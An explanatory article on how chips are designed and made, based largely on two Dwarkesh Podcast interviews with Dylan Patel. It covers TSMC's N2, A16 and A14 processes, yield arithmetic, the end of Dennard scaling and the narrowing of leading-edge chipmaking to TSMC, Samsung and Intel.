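# How the semiconductor industry works and whether chip supply can keep pace with AI

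## The two conversations and the steps in making a chip

A semiconductor chip is a thin piece of silicon with an electrical circuit on its surface. The circuit consists mainly of transistors, tiny switches that turn current on and off, and a large AI processor now has more than two hundred billion of them. The semiconductor industry designs and makes chips, as well as the machines and materials needed to produce them. Cars, refrigerators and phones all use chips, but since 2023 demand has grown fastest for accelerators, the chips that do the calculations in AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google makes a rival kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A company that wants to train a larger AI model or serve more customers needs more or better accelerators, and only a few factories can make them.

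Two long interviews on the Dwarkesh Podcast cover how the semiconductor industry works and how far it can expand. The main guest is Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis. He is not related to the host, Dwarkesh Patel, who goes by his first name, so "Patel" here means Dylan. In the first interview, *How the semiconductor industry actually works* (2 October 2024), Patel appeared with Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry. Patel returned alone for *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (13 March 2026).

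The two conversations cover how chips keep getting better, why so few companies can make the best ones, and whether supply can grow fast enough, up to 2030, for what AI companies want to build. The supply question was one topic among many in 2024 but took up most of the conversation by 2026.

Patel grew up in rural Georgia and got into hardware at eight, when his Xbox broke and he had to find a fix on internet forums. He stayed on the forums for years. After college he simulated hurricanes and wildfires for a financial company, and in 2020 he began writing seriously about chips. By October 2024 SemiAnalysis had 14 people. It sells a newsletter, but its larger clients pay for data on how many chips of each kind every company makes in a quarter, what parts go into them, where each data centre is and how fast it is being built.

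That business gives Patel good sources and also a stake. He said in 2026 that about 60 percent of it comes from AI labs, cloud companies and chipmakers, and 40 percent from hedge funds, which trade on what they learn. SemiAnalysis also lists government agencies among its clients. The firm has since moved closer to the stock market. AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research* reports that it entered a research partnership with Tema, a manager of exchange-traded funds, and 董's *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini* reports that it bought the investment research firm Citrini in September 2026. TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026) relayed an accusation that SemiAnalysis was acting as both player and referee. In early June the firm had predicted delays for a new type of optical part, and the shares of optical companies fell. At the end of the month it joined Tema in launching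 a fund aimed at optics, though nobody has shown that the timing was deliberate.

Hedge funds will pay for a forecast of shortage, so Patel's numbers need checking against sources without such customers. Still, the cloud companies that buy his data can compare it with their own order books, and they keep buying it. Patel says clients nearly always complain that his figures are too high, then accept them six months or a year later.

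Jon does not disclose his surname and covers his face on camera. He lives in Taiwan, where he started Asianometry in 2017 as a series of sightseeing videos for his mother. For years he made two videos a week alongside a full-time job and a textile business. He presents himself as a nervous generalist. When Dwarkesh asked how he keeps up with such a secretive field, Jon answered that he doesn't think he knows it. He said a leading etching specialist had once praised his grasp of lithography, while lithography specialists had praised his grasp of packaging. In his view, each expert knows one area deeply and nobody knows the whole field. Patel agreed, saying that the people who build the machines don't know exactly what TSMC and Intel do with them in production.

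In *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions*, a blogger with a degree in chip manufacturing guesses that it probably takes tens of thousands of people to make a GPU and perhaps a hundred to make a large AI model. He calls both estimates rough.

### From a design to a working accelerator

To design a chip such as Rubin, the Nvidia GPU generation that follows Blackwell, Nvidia's engineers write code in a specialised programming language that describes what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation software then turns the code into transistors and wires, places them, and checks that signals will arrive on time. This software is very expensive, and few people outside companies and graduate schools use it. Patel said in 2024 that the number of chip designers in the United States had barely grown in a long time; better software has increased how much each designer can produce.

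Nvidia owns no chip factory, or fab. It hires TSMC in Taiwan to make Rubin. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia's engineers must design for a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology that TSMC develops over years of experiments. Rubin's main dies use N3, or "3 nm". Such names once referred to a length in the transistor but no longer match the size of any part of it. In late 2026, N3 and its successor N2 make up the leading edge, the newest one or two nodes in volume production.

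A mask maker then writes the finished design onto a set of masks, one for each layer of the pattern. Patel compared a mask to a stencil. A 3 nm chip needs about 70 masks.

The fab begins with a blank wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, and builds the circuit upwards. First a machine deposits a thin film of metal or insulator. Another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. In the next step, lithography, a machine shines light through the mask, or bounces light off it, to print the pattern in the photoresist, one rectangle at a time, until it has covered the wafer. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist. Etching, usually with a reactive gas, cuts into the film wherever the resist is gone. Then the fab strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and starts on the next layer. The lowest layers form the transistors, and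 the upper layers form the wiring that connects them, which has some 15 levels of metal on an advanced chip.

Most layers use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nm on the best machines. About 20 of the 70 layers on a 3 nm wafer have detail fine enough to need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nm, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines. Every new pattern has to align with the one beneath to within about three nanometres, even after dozens of other steps in between. Dust would ruin this, so a fab replaces all its air every three seconds. Although lithography leaves no material on the wafer, Patel put it at around 30 percent of the cost of an advanced logic chip.

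Processing a wafer takes three months or more and involves thousands of steps. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical circuits, each of which is called a die when cut out. The lithography machine's printing field measures 26 by 33 mm, so no die can be larger than that, and about sixty dies of that size fit on a wafer.

Many of the dies won't work. Yield is the share that do, and it is hard to keep high because errors compound across steps. Jon gave the example of a thousand steps, each 98 or 99 percent successful, and put the resulting yield at 40 percent. That is far too high. At 99 percent a step, only about one die in 23,000 would survive, and a 40 percent yield requires 99.91 percent at every step. Patel erred in the other direction. He said that even "six sigma" quality would leave a very low yield after ten thousand steps, but at the usual meaning of that term, 3.4 faults per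 million, about 97 percent of the dies would be good. Both men were speaking off the cuff, and real defects don't occur one to a step. Still, the arithmetic shows why fabs work hard to improve each step by hundredths of a percent.

The foundry or a contractor touches each die with fine electrical probes to find the bad ones before cutting up the wafer. The good ones go on to packaging. A Rubin package contains two large processor dies joined together, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. A memory company builds each stack from dies of DRAM, ordinary working memory, which it makes in its own fab by the same cycle of depositing, printing and etching. Processor and memory have to sit close together because the processor would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. In TSMC's packaging method, called CoWoS, the dies and stacks sit side by side on a layer with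 very fine wiring, which sits on a base that connects to the circuit board. The package is then tested again, because a single bad part at this stage can waste all the good ones packaged with it.

The last step is installation. A server maker mounts the packages on boards and the boards in racks, with 72 GPUs to a rack in Nvidia's main design. A rack of the Blackwell generation draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes, and needs liquid cooling. Patel said technicians have to pull around 15 percent of newly installed Blackwells. Some only need to be plugged in again, and others go back to Nvidia or its partners.

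| Step | Kind of company | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon |
| Design software | Software firms | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA |
| Masks | Foundries and specialist mask makers | TSMC, Photronics, Tekscend, Dai Nippon Printing |
| Blank wafers | Silicon producers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco |
| Processing of wafers | Foundries | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
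| Machines for deposition and etching | Equipment makers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Machines for lithography | Equipment makers | ASML, Nikon, Canon (EUV: ASML only) |
| Machines for cleaning | Equipment makers | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
| Memory | Memory makers | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Machines for testing | Equipment makers | Advantest, Teradyne |
| Packaging | Foundries and packaging contractors | TSMC, ASE, Amkor |
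| Servers and racks | Electronics manufacturers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell |
| Data centres | Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave |

Amazon has built a data centre in as little as eight months, according to Patel, but a fab takes two to three years to build. A surge in orders at the bottom of the table can therefore take years to lead to new capacity higher up.

### Counting chips in gigawatts

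The basic unit of AI calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does each second. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, could do 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and its H100, released in 2022, could do about 1,000 trillion. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so it means little to compare speeds measured with numbers of different lengths.

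In 2024, people mostly measured the size of a whole data centre by counting GPUs, which was already getting awkward. When Dwarkesh asked how big the largest cluster would be in 2025, he wondered aloud whether to ask in H100s. Patel answered that it would have 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs of a newer type, two or three times as fast, which he equated to about a million H100s. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips fit this measure even less well.

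By March 2026 both men were using gigawatts as their unit. All these chips need electric power, and a site has to secure it before anyone can switch a chip on. The power supply also limits what the building can hold. On Patel's 2024 figures, an H100 uses about 700 watts by itself and 1,200 to 1,400 with its share of the server, network and cooling. A gigawatt would therefore run roughly 700,000 to 830,000 of them, or half a million chips at the 2,000 watts he gave for the next generation.

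Patel uses "a gigawatt of AI capacity" to mean the power that the servers themselves draw. Cooling uses additional power and some is lost in delivery, so the supply has to be 20 to 30 percent larger. The power plants need still more capacity to allow for maintenance and peaks.

Each gigawatt a cloud company plans to build also converts easily into dollars and into orders for TSMC and the memory makers. In March 2026 he estimated that building a gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion in capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) and that renting one costs around $10 billion a year. Filling it with Rubin chips would take about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM.

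Gigawatts measure electrical power, not computing. Later in 2026, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel expected the world to add about 30 gigawatts that year, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. He also said that the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If so, the 30 gigawatts added in 2026 can do as much work as 90 to 150 gigawatts of the previous generation, and a chart of gigawatts badly understates how fast computing capacity is growing.

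### The disagreement of 2024

In the first interview, Patel expected a training run of 10^30 FLOP by 2028 or 2029, tens of thousands of times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Jon did not dispute that TSMC could make the chips, but he had doubts about the money. He said supply for 2024 and 2025 was settled, but for 2026 and 2027 somebody had to convince the semiconductor industry that AI was where the profit was. For that to happen, he said, AI had to become a business on the scale of the smartphone.

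Patel replied that revenue didn't matter yet. A company spends on a cluster in one year, trains a model the next and collects from customers after that, so sales in 2025 and 2026 only had to justify the roughly $10 billion spent on OpenAI's computing in 2023 and early 2024. Investors would pay for the next round if they saw a good demonstration. He predicted that OpenAI would raise $50 billion to $100 billion within months, and that the big technology companies would keep spending too, because their chief executives were more afraid of investing too little than too much. He conceded that TSMC would need constant persuading, and that only steadily rising orders would persuade it.

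Jon thought it all depended on GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. If the model failed to impress, he said, "this is all void." He thought it was late, but Patel thought it was on time and would be very good.

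## TSMC's 2 nm process and how a new generation is developed

That argument over money was based on the assumption that chips would keep getting better. For about forty years, chips improved mainly because transistors shrank, but around 2005 shrinking stopped bringing most of its benefits. TSMC's newest generation in volume production, N2, depends on a new shape of transistor. Its successor for AI chips, A16, moves the power wires to the back of the wafer.

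Current enters a transistor at the source, crosses a short strip of silicon called the channel, and leaves at the drain. The gate sits next to the channel, separated from it by a very thin insulator. A voltage on the gate lets current through, and removing the voltage stops all but a small leakage current.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild, pointed out that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for a decade, reaching about 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The forecast, known as Moore's law, began as an observation about manufacturing costs and later became a timetable for the industry. Patel said in 2024 that engineers throughout the industry came to treat it as the word of God and worked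 on whatever the next shrink required.

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why smaller transistors were also better ones. Suppose every length in a transistor shrinks by 30 percent and the voltage falls by 30 percent too. Each transistor then fills half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and switches about 1.4 times as fast. The power it uses to switch is roughly

power = C × V² × f

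where C is the capacitance (the charge it takes to raise the circuit by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to 0.49, while the switching rate rises to 1.43. The product is 0.49. Half the power on half the area means the same heat from each square millimetre. A manufacturer could put twice as many transistors on a chip and run them 40 percent faster, and the chip would run no hotter.

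Dennard's rule stopped working because the voltage couldn't keep falling. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage reaches a threshold, and lowering that threshold makes the transistor leak more current when it is off. At room temperature, even an ideal conventional transistor leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold, so lowering it by another 200 would multiply the leakage by about two thousand. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for fast switching, so it could not keep falling either. It was a little over one volt in 2005 and is around 0.7 today, whereas Dennard's rule would have halved it every two generations. The insulator under the gate had also become so thin, about five atoms, that electrons passed straight through it.

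If the voltage stays the same, the same 30 percent shrink leaves each transistor using as much power as before on half the area, which doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Clock speeds therefore stopped climbing at a few gigahertz. Leakage was already a serious problem at 90 nm, so Patel's statement that Dennard scaling was still intact when the industry moved on from that node slightly overstates the case.

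Several separate techniques took the place of that rule. Chip designers used the extra transistors to add processor cores instead of making them faster, which suits AI calculations because thousands of multiplications can run at the same time. Manufacturers stretched the silicon so that current moves through it more easily, and replaced the gate insulator with a thicker material that has the same electrical effect. They also redesigned their standard circuit blocks to use fewer parts. Then they changed the shape of the transistor, first with the FinFET and now with N2.

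### From fins to nanosheets at N2

In the older flat transistor, the gate lay on top of the channel and controlled it from one side. As the source and drain moved closer together, the drain's electric field reached the part of the channel farthest from the gate and let current leak through. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers its top and both sides. TSMC made its first working 16 nm FinFET chip for a customer in 2014 and kept using FinFETs through N3.

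The gate still can't reach the bottom of a fin, where the fin joins the silicon underneath, and this becomes a problem at very short channel lengths. Fins also come in whole numbers, so a designer who needs slightly more current than two fins can carry has to add a third, which takes up more area.

N2 replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each enclosed by the gate, as TechSpot describes. This design is called gate-all-around. To build it, the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then cuts them into narrow stacks. An etch that removes silicon-germanium but hardly touches silicon leaves the silicon sheets suspended between their supports. The fab then fills the gaps around them with insulator and gate metal, one atomic layer at a time. Because the gate surrounds each sheet, less current leaks and the chip can run at a lower voltage. Designers can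 also make the sheets wider or narrower, whereas they could adjust the width of a fin transistor only by adding or removing whole fins.

TSMC started volume production of 2 nm chips in the last quarter of 2025, as it announced on its website (Tom's Hardware). The first output came from Fab 22 in Kaohsiung (Focus Taiwan, 2025).

### Power from the back of the wafer at A16

A processor that uses 1,000 watts at 0.75 volts draws about 1,300 amperes. On an ordinary chip, all of this current enters from the top and flows down through about 15 levels of metal, which get finer and more resistive towards the transistors. The voltage lost equals current times resistance, so at 1,300 amperes, a resistance of only 40 millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by about 0.05 volts, or 7 percent of the supply. Engineers can widen the power wires to reduce this loss, but that leaves less space for the wires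 that carry signals.

Backside power delivery puts the power wires on the back of the wafer and keeps the signal wires on the front. The fab builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual, bonds that face to a second wafer for support, flips the bonded pair over and removes nearly all of the first wafer's silicon. It then makes contacts to the transistors from behind and lays thick power wires on the back. This gives the current a shorter, wider path and frees space on the front for signal wiring.

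AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* compares three ways to deliver power from the back of a chip. The simplest runs power to a rail buried beside the transistors. Intel's PowerVia connects power to the transistor's contact. TSMC's Super Power Rail, for A16, connects it directly to each source and drain, which saves the most area but is the hardest and most expensive to make. In every version, the very thin silicon spreads heat badly, and the metal on the back blocks engineers' view when they look for faults in a finished chip.

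Intel introduced backside power before TSMC and ships it on its 18A process. TSMC planned it for N2P, an improved version of N2, but took it out. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®*, sees N2 as a way to manage risk, because it introduces the new transistor alone and leaves the power wiring for later. This makes sense for a process with thousands of steps, because if yield collapses after two big changes are made together, it is hard to tell which one caused it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* reports that A16 keeps transistors similar to N2's, which also makes it easier for customers to carry their designs over.

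TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, will deliver power from the front of the chip, as N2 does, and TSMC (2026) plans another version of N2 for the same year. Hutcheson had expected otherwise, giving 65 percent odds that N2 would be a transitional generation before A16. Hutcheson also thought N2 was probably TSMC's last generation with front-side power.

TSMC scheduled A16 for late 2026, and it may be behind schedule. In August, Android Authority relayed a Taiwanese report that development was complete and that volume production would start in the fourth quarter. On 11 November, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still described A16 as a 2026 target that had brought in no revenue.

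### Finding the recipe

A new node is a recipe of thousands of steps, which TSMC develops by experiment. In 2024, Jon described the routine as changing one part of the recipe and seeing whether the result is better. Patel compared it to turning knobs on every machine in the line. An engineer might raise the pressure in one deposition tool, or slightly change the temperature or chemical mix in an etching tool. The team then measures yield, speed and power. A change that improves one often harms another. For example, lowering the threshold voltage makes a transistor faster but also makes it leak more current.

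Wafers usually travel through a fab in batches of 25. Engineers can split a batch, process some wafers at the standard setting and others at a new one, and compare the results. They can't test every combination of settings, because even a hundred process variables with three settings each would allow about 5 × 10^47 combinations, and one complete pass through the fab takes three months or more. They therefore do much of the work in short loops, in which they put a test wafer through a few steps and then examine it under a microscope. For complete runs, they like to use test chips with large blocks of memory, because every memory cell has an address, so engineers can locate a failed cell on the wafer.

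Choosing what to try next depends heavily on experience. Patel said it takes doctorates in chemistry, physics and electrical engineering, plus a lot of intuition, and that an etching specialist may know nothing about the finished chip. Jon compared the training to an apprenticeship, in which one etching specialist teaches the next. He said the United States lost much of this skill when apprentices stopped coming, while universities such as National Tsing Hua in Taiwan kept training new ones. He also recalled that TSMC put researchers on a night shift for a year or two to finish its FinFET process, so that experiments could continue overnight.

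### Yield, step by step

Jon's example of a thousand steps, with the numbers corrected, shows why such small adjustments are worth the trouble. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, then

yield = pⁿ

If making a chip takes a thousand steps and each step succeeds 99.91 percent of the time, the yield is about 40 percent and each die has an average of 0.92 fatal faults. An 80 percent yield requires a success rate of 99.978 percent per step, or 0.22 faults per die. To double its yield from 40 to 80 percent, the fab therefore has to eliminate about three quarters of the fatal faults.

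Fabs more often count faults by area. In the simplest model

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres, D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and e is about 2.718. The largest die a lithography machine can print covers 8.58 square centimetres, so a 40 percent yield corresponds to about 0.107 defects per square centimetre. On the same wafer, a phone processor of one square centimetre would yield 90 percent. This is one reason phone chips usually come first on a new node and big AI chips follow later. (Real defects tend to cluster, which makes yields somewhat better than the formula predicts.)

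Designers of large dies also allow for some defects. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 main processing blocks switched on, so a die can have several defective blocks and still be usable.

TSMC doesn't publish its yields. TechNode (2026) reported in April that TSMC said N2 was improving faster than N3 had, and that it planned to ramp up five N2 fabs during the year. Sales give some independent support for the claim about N2's improvement. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a transcript of the company's October results call, N2 brought in 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. N3 had reached 6 percent at the same point after its launch, when TSMC was a much smaller company.

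The early wafers are expensive, though, because a new fab incurs most of its costs from the first day but takes a while to produce many good chips. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4 percent that quarter, mainly because of N2, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

### What each generation gains

The table uses TSMC's own published figures. A designer can have either the full speed gain at the old power or the full power saving at the old speed, or part of each. Logic density covers only the circuits that calculate. Whole-chip density assumes a mix of 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*.

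| Node | Compared with | Extra speed | Or less power | Density | Volume production | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N7 | about 15% | about 30% | 1.8× logic | 2020 | 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue |
| N3 (figures for N3E, the version of 2023) | N5 | about 20% | over 30% | 1.6× logic | 2022 | 33% of wafer revenue; more fabs under construction |
| N2 | N3E | 10–15% | 25–30% | 1.15× whole chip, up to 1.2× logic | End of 2025 | 8% of wafer revenue; capacity of the N2 family to more than double in 2027 |
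| A16 | N2P | 8–10% | 15–20% | 1.07–1.10× whole chip | Planned for end of 2026 | No revenue yet in November |
| A14 | N2 | up to 15% | up to 30% | over 1.2× logic | Planned for 2028 | In development; trial production in 2027 |

A customer's chip may well do worse than this. According to eeNews Europe, the result also depends on the design rules, the mix of circuits and the power delivery.

The power savings TSMC publishes for each new process hardly shrank from N7 to N2. By its figures, N7 uses 55 percent less power than its 16 nm process, or about 33 percent less per step, since a 10 nm node came in between. N5 then saved about 30 percent, N3E a little over 30 and N2 between 25 and 30. A16 is the first to save clearly less, though it arrives only about a year after N2. All of these savings are far below the 66 percent that a Dennard step would have delivered at the same speed. Patel said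 in 2024 that moving from 5 nm to 3 nm saves only about 20 percent of the power per transistor, and that such savings had been dwindling. TSMC's figure for that move is over 30 percent, but both could be right, because designers often use part of the saving to raise speed instead.

The slowdown is much clearer in density. In the same 16 nm comparison, logic density tripled over two steps, a factor of 1.7 per step. The factor was 1.8 for N5, 1.6 for N3E and at most 1.2 for N2.

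For anyone with a fixed supply of electricity, the difference between 20 and 30 percent compounds with each new process. Three steps that each cut power use by 20 percent would allow about twice as much work per watt. On TSMC's figures, the three steps from N7 to N2 allow about 2.8 times as much, over seven years. That is still slower than the three to five times Patel claims for a single new generation of accelerators, so most of the accelerator gain has to come from chip design and packaging.

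### Why on-chip memory has nearly stopped shrinking

An accelerator keeps the data it is working on in SRAM, fast memory on the processor die. Each bit takes six transistors. Four form two small circuits that keep each other stable, one at 1 and the other at 0, and the remaining two connect these circuits to the wires for reading and writing.

TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.027 square micrometres at N7 and 0.021 at N5. At N3E it was still 0.021, even though logic had become 1.6 times as dense. Much of the progress in logic came from removing parts such as fins and wires. The densest SRAM cell already had only one fin per transistor, so it could not be shrunk in the same way.

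The transistors in a memory cell also have to match. Neighbouring transistors always differ slightly, and the differences grow as transistors shrink because a few atoms more or less have a larger effect. A badly matched cell can lose its bit when the processor reads it, or fail to store a new one. The H100's 50-megabyte shared cache has about 420 million cells, so if one in a million were faulty, it would have about 420 bad bits. Spare rows of cells can replace some of them, but designers can't let the fault rate rise much.

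Patel's remark that SRAM "doesn't scale at all" was therefore right for the step he was discussing, from 5 nm to 3 nm. At N2, however, TSMC's engineers reported an SRAM density of about 38 million bits per square millimetre, roughly a tenth more than at N3. Nanosheet transistors help because their gates control the channel better and they vary less from one to another.

SRAM, which stores data on the die, is the part that shrinks least with a new node. Between N5 and N3E, a designer who wanted twice as much SRAM had to give it nearly twice the area. This weakens another of Patel's arguments, that a new node saves more power than one would expect from the figures for single transistors because a denser chip can keep more data on the die and fetch less from outside memory. He is right that moving data uses a lot of power. His example was multiplying two matrices of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers. At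 16 bits a number, the two matrices and the result fill 384 megabytes, nearly eight times the H100's shared cache, so the chip has to keep fetching pieces.

### From two years to three

Patel also said that new nodes used to come every two years "like clockwork", and that 5 nm and 3 nm then took three years each. He was right that new nodes now take longer, but 5 nm took only two years. TSMC dates volume production at 7 nm to 2018, 5 nm to 2020, 3 nm to 2022 and 2 nm to the end of 2025. The 3 nm process started at the very end of 2022, more than two and a half years after 5 nm, and the first iPhones to use it went on sale in September 2023, three years after the first with 5 nm chips. N2 took another three years, and A14 should take between two and three.

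TSMC fills the longer gaps between generations with smaller improvements, so its list of process names can make progress look faster than it is. N2P was due in the second half of 2026, and N2X, a faster version, in 2027. N2U follows in 2028 and offers 3 to 4 percent more speed or 8 to 10 percent less power than N2P. A13 follows in 2029 and is a version of A14 with 6 percent less area.

A company that already has an AI chip on A16 would save little power by moving to A14. N2P uses 5 to 10 percent less power than N2, and A16 uses 15 to 20 percent less than N2P, so A16 uses 19 to 28 percent less than N2. TSMC promises that A14 will use up to 30 percent less than N2. The company could fit more circuits on the die with A14, but it would lose A16's backside power delivery. TSMC plans to combine A14's transistors with backside power delivery in A12, in 2029.

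A14 is on schedule, according to a July report by Chen (2026), *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*. In October, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said that more customers were working on A14 than had worked on N2 at the same stage.

Wei has also said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a generation such as A14, build the capacity and reach large-scale production, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). With a new generation every three years or less, TSMC has to work on at least two at once. A generation started today would reach full scale between 2031 and 2033. More money can buy more wafers before 2030, but they will come from processes already on the roadmap.

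## How leading-edge chipmaking came down to TSMC, Samsung and Intel

Only Samsung and Intel have processes close to TSMC's N2, and Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* names them as TSMC's only remaining competitors at advanced nodes. Around 2000, more than two dozen firms made advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. The reasons most of them stopped also affect how much a well-funded newcomer could add to the supply of AI chips before 2030.

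### From integrated firms to foundries

In the 1960s, a chip company did almost everything itself, including building the machines in its factory. Jon said this changed as engineers who thought they could build better machines left, started companies and sold the machines back to their old employers. Chipmakers that bought from outside got better equipment, since a toolmaker with ten customers can spend more on development than one chipmaker's workshop. Some companies kept making their own machines for decades, which Jon said were still good but nowhere near competitive.

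Chip companies kept design and manufacturing together for longer. Morris Chang, who had worked at Texas Instruments and General Instrument, noticed that many chip designers wanted to start their own companies but couldn't raise the money for a fab. In 1987 he founded TSMC to make their chips. According to *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions*, the Taiwanese government paid half of TSMC's startup costs, and the company at first made the least profitable parts for Intel and other firms with their own fabs.

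Designers then needed a way to design chips for factories that other companies ran. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), describes how a foundry gives its customers a process design kit. The kit contains the rules and models they need to design for the foundry's process without learning the details of the manufacturing process itself.

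This made it much cheaper to start a chip company. About 250 "fabless" firms, meaning chip companies without a fab, appeared in Silicon Valley between 1985 and 1994, including Nvidia, according to Yeung, Huang and Xing's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere*. AMD co-founder Jerry Sanders told a conference in 1991 that "real men have fabs", but AMD spun off its own fabs in 2009. Yeung and colleagues say the spin-off saved the company from bankruptcy. Fabless firms' share of industry revenue rose from 7.6 percent in 2000 to about a third in 2020. By 2025 it was 47 percent, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*.

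Other investors in Asia copied TSMC, and Jon mentioned Silterra in Malaysia, Chartered in Singapore, one foundry in Hong Kong and several in Japan. None of them makes leading-edge chips today. GlobalFoundries, which took over AMD's fabs with money from Abu Dhabi, later bought Chartered and then IBM's chip factories. Despite this capacity, it cancelled its 7 nm process in 2018. It now makes specialised chips on older nodes and had revenue of $6.79 billion in 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined* reports.

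### The count at each node

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted the chipmakers that, as of 2019, had or planned factories for a given node or a smaller one.

| Node | First mass production | Chipmakers | US | Japan | Taiwan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 | 24 | 18 | 13 |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 72 | 18 | 10 | 13 |
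| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The table exaggerates how many companies used to be at the leading edge, because it isn't limited to logic chips and includes companies that reached a node long after it was new, such as many of the 19 Chinese firms at 180 nm. WikiChip's *Technology Node*, which counts only companies with a leading-edge logic fab, lists 27 at 180 nm. Both counts eventually fall to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. In 2016 GlobalFoundries was still a fourth, according to SemiWiki's *The 2016 Leading Edge Semiconductor Landscape*. China's SMIC has since made 7 nm chips without EUV machines, but no company has joined those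 three at 5 nm or below.

### What an empty fab costs

Yeung and colleagues put the cost of a leading-edge fab at about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s. That is a hundredfold rise in forty years, or about 12 percent a year. The industry calls this trend Rock's law. Most of the money goes on machines, which the owner has to buy before selling a single wafer, so the cost of each wafer depends heavily on how many the fab makes:

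cost per wafer = (fixed costs per year ÷ wafers per year) + variable cost per wafer

Suppose a $20 billion fab can process 50,000 wafers a month, and its owner writes off the cost over five years, or $4 billion a year. Yeung and colleagues say running such a fab for ten years costs about as much as building it, which adds $2 billion a year at full capacity. Assume half of that running cost is fixed, for staff and maintenance, and half varies with output, at about $1,700 a wafer.

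A fab's owner also has to develop the manufacturing process. ICLE puts TSMC's research spending at $6.4 billion in 2024. At that rate, with three years between generations, TSMC spends about $19 billion on research per generation, or $3.8 billion a year if spread over five years.

| Output per month | Fab and running costs per wafer | Research per wafer | Total per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 wafers, one fab a fifth full | $43,300 | $32,000 | $75,300 |
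| 50,000 wafers, one full fab | $10,000 | $6,400 | $16,400 |
| 150,000 wafers, three full fabs | $10,000 | $2,100 | $12,100 |

Press reports have put the price of a 2 nm wafer at around $30,000. At that price, the company making 10,000 wafers a month loses $45,000 per wafer, and the company making 150,000, Dwarkesh's rough guess for TSMC's 3 nm output, earns about $18,000 per wafer. The gap would be wider in practice, because a fab that processes fewer wafers has fewer chances to find out what is lowering its yield.

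A foundry can fill a fab more easily than a company that makes only its own chips, because it pools orders from many customers whose sales rise and fall at different times. The foundry with the most advanced process also gets better prices. In 2019 TSMC was the only pure foundry making 7 nm chips, and its revenue per wafer was 13 percent higher than in 2014. Over the same period, revenue per wafer fell by 2 percent at GlobalFoundries, 14 percent at UMC and 19 percent at SMIC, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. TSMC has put 30 to 50 percent of its revenue into capital expenditure since 2009, so higher prices for one generation of chips help pay for the next.

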